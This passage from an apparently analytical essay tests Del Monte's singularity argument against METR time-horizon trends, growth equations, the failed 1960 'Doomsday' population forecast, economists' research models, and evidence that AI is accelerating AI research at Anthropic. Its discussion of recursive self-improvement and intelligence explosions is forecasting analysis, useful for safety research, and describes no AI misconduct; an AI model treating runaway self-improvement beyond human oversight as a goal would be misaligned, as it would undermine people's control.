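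Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the middle forecast by 21 months. The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than six, but moving from one to the other shifts the forecast by 11 months with a four-month doubling time and 19 months with a seven-month one.

Errors in timing the human testers would also affect the level much more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results without METR's assumption that its human completion times are exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were off by as much as people differ from one another, which would change the date by about five months at the faster rate. The recalculation did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled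 people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

The doubling time is harder to settle. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates 3.5 months for recent models but predicts a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly without spending much more overall because it began as a tiny share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If the faster rate lasted two years, horizons would still end up about ten times as long as they would at the slower rate.

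So far, forecasters have erred in the other direction, by being too cautious. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model METR had measured, at about five hours, Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run rate gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in March.

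The dates in the table apply to tidy benchmark tasks at a 50% success rate. For real research tasks at OpenAI, Naam estimates a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. A work-year is almost 13 doublings from there, which would take until early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and until 2034 if each takes seven. OpenAI's own data imply much slower growth for this horizon, roughly one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, which is very uncertain, a work-year would be about 20 years away, close to Del Monte's 2045.

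Even the slower benchmark trend becomes hard to interpret when extended to 2045. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from March 2026, it would reach about 50 million work-years by then. No person could attempt a task that long, and METR does not count work as one long task if many people could share it.

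## Working out whether growth leads to a singularity

Premise 4 of Del Monte's argument is that exponential growth leads to the singularity. But a quantity that grows exponentially is still finite after any number of doublings. No date on the curve is special either. The point where the curve seems to bend sharply upward depends on the chart's scale. If the vertical axis runs to 10,000 instead of 100, the same bend appears 6.6 doublings later.

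The singularity therefore has to come from something besides exponential growth. It could come from a threshold, such as the point where machines surpass human intelligence, or from a rising percentage growth rate, which can take a quantity to infinity in a finite time.

In the Business Insider India interview, Del Monte describes the singularity as the point where machines outmatch all humans combined, which supports reading it as a threshold. On that reading, premise 4 follows easily from premise 3, because an exponential that continues long enough passes any finite level. A rising growth rate could bring the date much closer, though, and the self-improvement loop that Del Monte described in 2015 might make the rate rise.

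### The growth equation

One equation covers both kinds of growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*

Here *A* is the level of capability, the left side is how fast it is rising, and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* describes how much existing capability helps to produce more. If *p* is 0, *A* gains the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate keeps rising. This is hyperbolic growth, and starting from *A*₀ it reaches infinity at

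*t*ₛ = *A*₀^(1−*p*) / (*c*(*p* − 1)).

With *A*₀ = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 2, the formula gives 1/0.5, or two years. With *p* = 1 and everything else the same, *A* grows by a factor of only 2.7 in those two years.

| Years | Exponential (*p* = 1) | Hyperbolic (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 1.99 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 2 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve takes a year to double, then six months, then three. If the human level were 1,000, the hyperbolic curve would pass it less than a day before reaching infinity, while the exponential curve would pass it after almost 14 years.

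An exponent only slightly above 1 is hard to detect. With *p* = 1.1, *A* reaches infinity after 20 years, but after two years it is only about 5% larger than it would be under exponential growth.

A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee that a measure will become infinite, either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise forever, but the measure would still be finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind, in which *A* log *A* replaces *A*^*p*, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

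Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite once a system stops failing. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system might still lack abilities the test leaves out.

### Generations that keep getting shorter

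In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described another way growth could become infinite. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations of machines therefore fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that if each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years.

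Ord proved that progress in separate steps like these reaches infinity in finite time only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If no step can be shorter than some minimum, even enormous gains per step won't reach infinity in finite time.

A minimum generation length seems likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model can take three months or more. With a three-month minimum, Solomonoff's generations would last 24, 12 and 6 months, then 3 months each. Growth would become exponential, but speed would still rise sixteenfold every year. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how short this can make it.

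### The forecast of infinite population in 2026

The best-known forecast to use the growth equation was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that animals compete more as they multiply, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

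*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

It corresponds to the growth equation with *p* just above 2. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is close for nineteen centuries of rough population figures. The fitted date for infinite population had a margin of 5.5 years, but the article's title gave an exact day, Friday, November 13, 2026. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), the day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

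The curve matched world population well for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. Yakovenko's data show a clear departure after 2000. For mid-2023, the formula gives about 54 billion people, but the actual figure was 8.06 billion, and the predicted day has since passed.

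The forecast failed because the equation made growth depend only on the number of people, and people began having fewer children. Yakovenko cites a 2024 report that the world's fertility rate would soon fall below the level that keeps population constant, if it had not already. The fit also combined two different periods. Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

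Von Foerster and colleagues assured readers that they were extending their evidence by only 4%. The extension was 4% in time, but over those years their curve took the population from under 3 billion to infinity. Nearly all the growth in a hyperbolic curve comes near its end, where there are no data yet. A close fit to AI's past progress would have the same weakness, so a forecast of runaway growth also needs evidence that the feedback behind it will last.

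### When AI systems do the research

For AI, the proposed feedback is that better systems do more of the research that produces better systems. Economists have a standard model of research, introduced by Charles Jones in 1995, that gives a condition for this to run away:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

*A* is now the quality of AI software, *L* is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ*L*^λ/*A*^β. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as *A* rises.

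If AI does all the research, *L* is no longer fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate becomes

δ*k*^λ*A*^(λ−β).

The proportional growth rate of *A* rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort. In the growth equation, *p* = 1 + λ − β.

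With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software quality multiplies research output by 1.74 and the difficulty of the next advance by 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 23%. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls by 19% with each doubling. Most published estimates of *r* for AI are above 1, but their margins of error are wide. Chan and colleagues add that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits.

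### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports their finding that chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Companies kept up the pace by putting far more money and people into the research.

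Other fields show the same pattern. Thorstad cites a study finding that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of medical research yielded over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI developers have also used up some easy gains, since they can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

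This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is greater than λ, which is what would prevent runaway research. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes *r* about 5 in Jones's model. So even in the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, progress would have sped up if every doubling of chip density had also doubled research effort. The figure is too high for a comparison with AI software, though, because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending on equipment as well as researchers.

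### Chalmers and Thorstad on self-improvement

Good's argument that machines could keep designing better machines depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer.

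Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would then be only about 21%, even after infinitely many generations. But if each gain after the first 10% were 98% as large as the one before, the total improvement would be about 130-fold. So machines could still improve enormously if returns diminished slowly enough.

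To defend his thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they could design, since Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Turing was also much better at designing computers than many people who may have been just as intelligent. Both objections succeed, so the example doesn't show that design ability keeps pace with intelligence through dozens of generations.

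Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who divides the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, *p* is 1. Bostrom reached *p* = 2 by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, on the grounds that computer capacity had been doubling about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The chip data contradict his claim that effort was roughly constant. Thorstad also doubts that capacity is a good measure of intelligence, because the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

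Thorstad also objects that one bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. This rules out an infinite speed-up but not rapid change, since, as Ord notes, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Computing power could be a tighter bottleneck, because researchers need it to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what happens if extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra computers. A fixed stock of computers would then limit effective research effort, however many AI researchers there were. Software progress could run away only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. This is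 a stronger objection than the general one about diminishing returns, because it could block runaway growth even where *r* appears to be above 1. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. Ord's analysis of scales weakens this point. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so programs that gain the same number of points each year exponentially increase their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a reasonable candidate, although spending on computing also rose exponentially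 over the same period.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts sustained, accelerating growth until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But Del Monte's threshold doesn't require growth to accelerate, or to continue after machines have passed humanity.

### A burst of growth that later stops

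Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would slow down twice, though he allows for other patterns. As AI takes over the research, growth would speed up until the research cycle could not get any shorter. It would then continue at a fast exponential rate before leveling off at a ceiling.

Machines could pass humans before growth slowed, even if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, *r* is about 0.6. With those values, if automation raised a company's research effort a thousandfold and its software had been doubling in efficiency every year, progress would immediately become 32 times as fast and then slow by 19% with each doubling. It would return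 to its old pace after almost five years, when the software would be 100,000 times as efficient as at the start.

Del Monte's threshold could come well before that. If intelligence adds up across individuals, two million researcher-equivalents would need to grow 4,000-fold, to about eight billion, to match everyone alive. In this example, that takes about 20 months. The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that there are enough computers for experiments. It also treats billions of copies of an expert AI researcher as equal to humanity's combined intelligence, although the copies might all lack the same abilities.

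Growth might also level off too early to produce a singularity. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible intelligence, so intelligence can probably go well beyond the human level. But Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion far below the theoretical maximum, including the design of today's neural networks and gaps in the available training data.

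## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems now speed up the research that improves them, a developer's records should show that its models are improving faster than before because of help from AI, not extra computing power, staff or money. Anthropic's safety policy contains almost the same test, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under the policy, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must plausibly explain the difference. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

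### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence of a speed-up is a break in the trend of AI capabilities, which would appear as a steeper line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI checked four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including its own index and METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate lines for models that reason step by step and models that don't. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

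That speed-up seems to come from a new training method, so a trend break alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research. A break is also easier to find if researchers choose its date after seeing the data.

Randomized trials are better at showing whether AI causes a speedup. Researchers randomly assign tasks to people working with or without AI, then compare how long the tasks take. But these trials cover tasks lasting hours, and a company's progress also depends on which experiments it runs and how long those experiments take. Records of code and working time cover the whole company, but they measure activity rather than discoveries. Staff surveys are the weakest evidence because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

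### Developer trials and staff reports

METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, is the best-known demonstration that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Relative to working without AI, the AI-allowed tasks therefore took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed.

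The AI tools in that trial are now out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, but in February 2026 it reported that many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

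Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and another survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

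In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticized the staff survey behind it for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even honest, careful answers may measure how much more work people do rather than how much faster research advances. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who builds ten extra charts in an afternoon has done far more work, but the charts may not improve the next model.

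Code counts have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

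Writing eight times as much code can merely double research output. Suppose output is *q*^*s* × *w*^(1−*s*), where *q* is the amount of code, *w* is all other work and *s* is the importance of code. If *w* stays the same and code matters as much as everything else together (*s* = ½), eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold. If *s* is a third, output doubles.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which grades its research work from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with AI fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached level 4 on 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The index measures how much of the work AI does, so it could rise quickly without the models improving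 any faster.

| Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Time on tasks with and without AI | 19% slower |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | Workers' own estimates | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Workers' own estimates | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's code records | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times |
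| Kwa's calculation from those records | Researchers' total output | More than 2 times |

None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving, so even if the figure of 12 were reliable, it would not mean that AI progress had become 12 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came closer to measuring progress itself when it examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR figures on training and computing power, shared test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

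In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October.

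METR's overall judgment has a wider margin of error than the index. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening, also includes METR's reasons the estimate might be wrong. It could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

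The result surprised some close observers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this number is very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, and that AI adds the other 0.8. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone.

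Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges. METR also says that its researchers disagree about how to interpret what they saw.

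Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out computing power, because developers also use computing power for experiments whose results never go into a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. METR saw Anthropic's figures and may have allowed for compute used in experiments, but readers can't tell whether it did.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the doubling to AI. If the pace had climbed steadily over the year to twice the old rate, the year's average would have been about 1.5 times the old rate. An average of 1.9 times suggests an early jump, though 1.5 is just inside METR's interval. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. For AI to explain most of the higher pace by October 2026, those other causes must have faded as AI's contribution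 grew. This could have happened, but it is a more complicated explanation than AI simply doubling the pace.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't very confident in this finding, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detail.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued that an overall doubling means AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

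Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing as before, any increase in the growth rate of effective compute must come from them. If both factors used to grow at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double that growth rate. If algorithms already contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

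Progress on algorithms in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, since Anthropic has been using up easy discoveries faster for several months. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

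Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which she finds striking. The match is weak confirmation, because METR considers those polls very weak evidence and Cotra's number depends heavily on her assumption about experiments. If researchers' work accounts for two-thirds of progress on algorithms instead of half, the required increase falls from a factor of 4–9 to about 3–5. If it accounts for only a third, the required increase rises to a factor of 8–27.

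Cotra then considers what happens if the gain compounds, with better models further speeding up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. She concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A measured pace of about twice the old one can lead to very different outcomes, depending on how much each step of progress speeds up the next. In simplified form, suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. If each step of that size doubles the pace, the next steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the entire infinite series fits into one year. If each step raises the pace by only 20%, the steps take 6, 5, 4.2 months and so on, and the series lasts three years. If the steps do not raise the pace at all, Anthropic continues at twice its old speed. In practice, the steps could not keep shrinking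 forever, because a research cycle takes some minimum amount of time.

METR's figure of 1.9 is a single rate for the whole period since October 2025. It shows that the line became steeper, but Cotra's extrapolation requires the line to keep getting steeper. The evidence that some growth rates have risen recently supports her, but the public can't see how strong it is. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding. She also says the tenfold estimate is very uncertain and that the true value could plausibly be much higher or lower.

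### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved while the company's computing power, staff and budget were also growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared in September, examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if those inputs stopped growing. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, and his coauthors call this self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham also works at METR, so the disagreement is partly between colleagues.

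The paper follows the effect around a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. After an adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find, progress accelerates by itself if

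return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1.

The paper uses a value of 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It uses Epoch AI's data to estimate the effect of algorithms on capabilities at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. The middle value must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

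Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI speeds up AI research using reports of a fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by about 48%, but research effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing.

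By this estimate, the loop would have to become a little less than twice as strong, whereas Naam estimates that it would have to become five to ten times stronger.

The paper's conclusion is less secure than a comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. The calculation also mixes two models, because the survey was about Mythos Preview while the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8. Finally, 9% is an average since early 2025, but the paper expects the effect of each point to be increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

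The same calculation works for the polls that METR collected. Staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If research effort also doubled, the loop would be self-sustaining as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. If researchers' work makes up only half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about 2.3 points. The polls are too unreliable to settle whether the loop is self-sustaining, but they show how quickly the September estimate could go out of date.

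The assumed return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and use threefold. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, the return rises from 1 to 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to less than 8% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

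A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it, because as AI improves some parts of training, the parts it cannot improve become the bottleneck. The paper calls this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It considers growth spurts more likely in work whose results a computer can check, such as making existing models run faster, than in designing new kinds of model. AI may also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work.

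Cotra and Cunningham could both be right about the present. AI could double Anthropic's pace while new chips and staff keep arriving, even if progress would slow once they stopped. The two differ more over the near future. Cotra's extrapolation requires the loop to be strong enough to sustain acceleration already, or within months. The paper finds the loop too weak so far, but doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

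### Money and other companies

Revenue can create a second feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

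Part of that increase comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's own growth sped up. Revenue still matters to METR's finding because a company whose income grows tenfold a year can pay for many more experiments and much more training data. An outsider would need to know how much Anthropic spends on each to separate the effect of that spending from the effect of AI assistance.

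Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. The company reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

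Both statements could be accurate if the effect appeared only recently, or if discoveries became harder to find and AI's help made up for it. In the second case, the index would have slowed without AI, so a steady line would hide AI's contribution. But an executive's remark is much weaker evidence than a published index. Until Google releases newer figures, the October report is a reason not to assume that what METR found at Anthropic is happening throughout the industry.

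### Measurements that would decide the question

The index itself should be enough to distinguish between the two views within about a year. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If the pace stays at 20, they will gain 15 points in the next nine months. If the pace doubles with every 10 points, as in the fastest example above, they will gain 20 points in nine months and another 10 in the six weeks after that. Outsiders can make this comparison only if Anthropic publishes scores for its internal models, since its released models lag behind them.

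To find out why the pace changed, they would also need to know how Anthropic divides its research spending among staff, experiments, data and running AI agents, and how fast spending on each has grown. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for this information and for the training compute of models released since 2024. The compute figures would show whether algorithms are improving threefold or tenfold a year, and so whether the threshold is nearer 15% or 8% per point.

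A company could run an experiment to measure how much a better model speeds up its AI research. It could give a new internal model to half its research teams, chosen at random, while the rest keep the old one for a few weeks. If the new model scores two points higher and its teams make 30% more progress toward better algorithms, the effect is about 15% per point. Research progress would be difficult to judge over a few weeks, and withholding the new model from half the teams would slow the company's work. But the company would not have to rely on researchers' guesses about their own productivity.

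The company could also vary how much computing power each team receives for experiments, which would test Cotra's assumption that computing power matters as much as researchers' work. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers instead to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expect little from extra researchers alone, a shortage of computing power could stop the loop even if AI can do all of the researchers' work.

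## Testing the prediction against economic growth

If AI becomes able to do most of what people do, the effects should spread far beyond AI companies and show up in national statistics. Economists look at output, the value of everything an economy produces, and at productivity, the output per hour of work or per unit of labor and capital. These figures cover nursing and plumbing as well as coding, and developers can't train a model to score well on them.

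Economic growth is only an indirect test of Del Monte's argument, because the argument's threshold concerns intelligence, not output. Machines could outthink all humans combined while gross domestic product (GDP) kept growing by 2% or 3% a year, perhaps because companies were slow to adopt them or the law still required a human doctor. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that gains mostly in math and coding, however fast, would change society much in the near term, because AI has so far done little to improve most other jobs.

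GDP can also be a poor guide to technological progress. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and over long periods, but argues that the link is weak between possible futures. The better of two futures may often be the one with slower GDP growth.

Slow growth therefore doesn't show that machines are still below the human level. Growth of 20% a year in a rich country would be much stronger evidence that they had reached it, since no rich country has sustained anything like that rate.

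### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of an article published in 2021. Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as the point when output growth passes 20% a year, so it is a different event from Del Monte's singularity.

Whether a singularity can happen depends on how easily computers replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computing by shifting so much work to computers that they spend a growing share of their budgets on them. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the inputs that improve slowly hold back growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labor force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range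 of his chart.

| Indicator | What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labor and capital | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s, and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Rising by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly |
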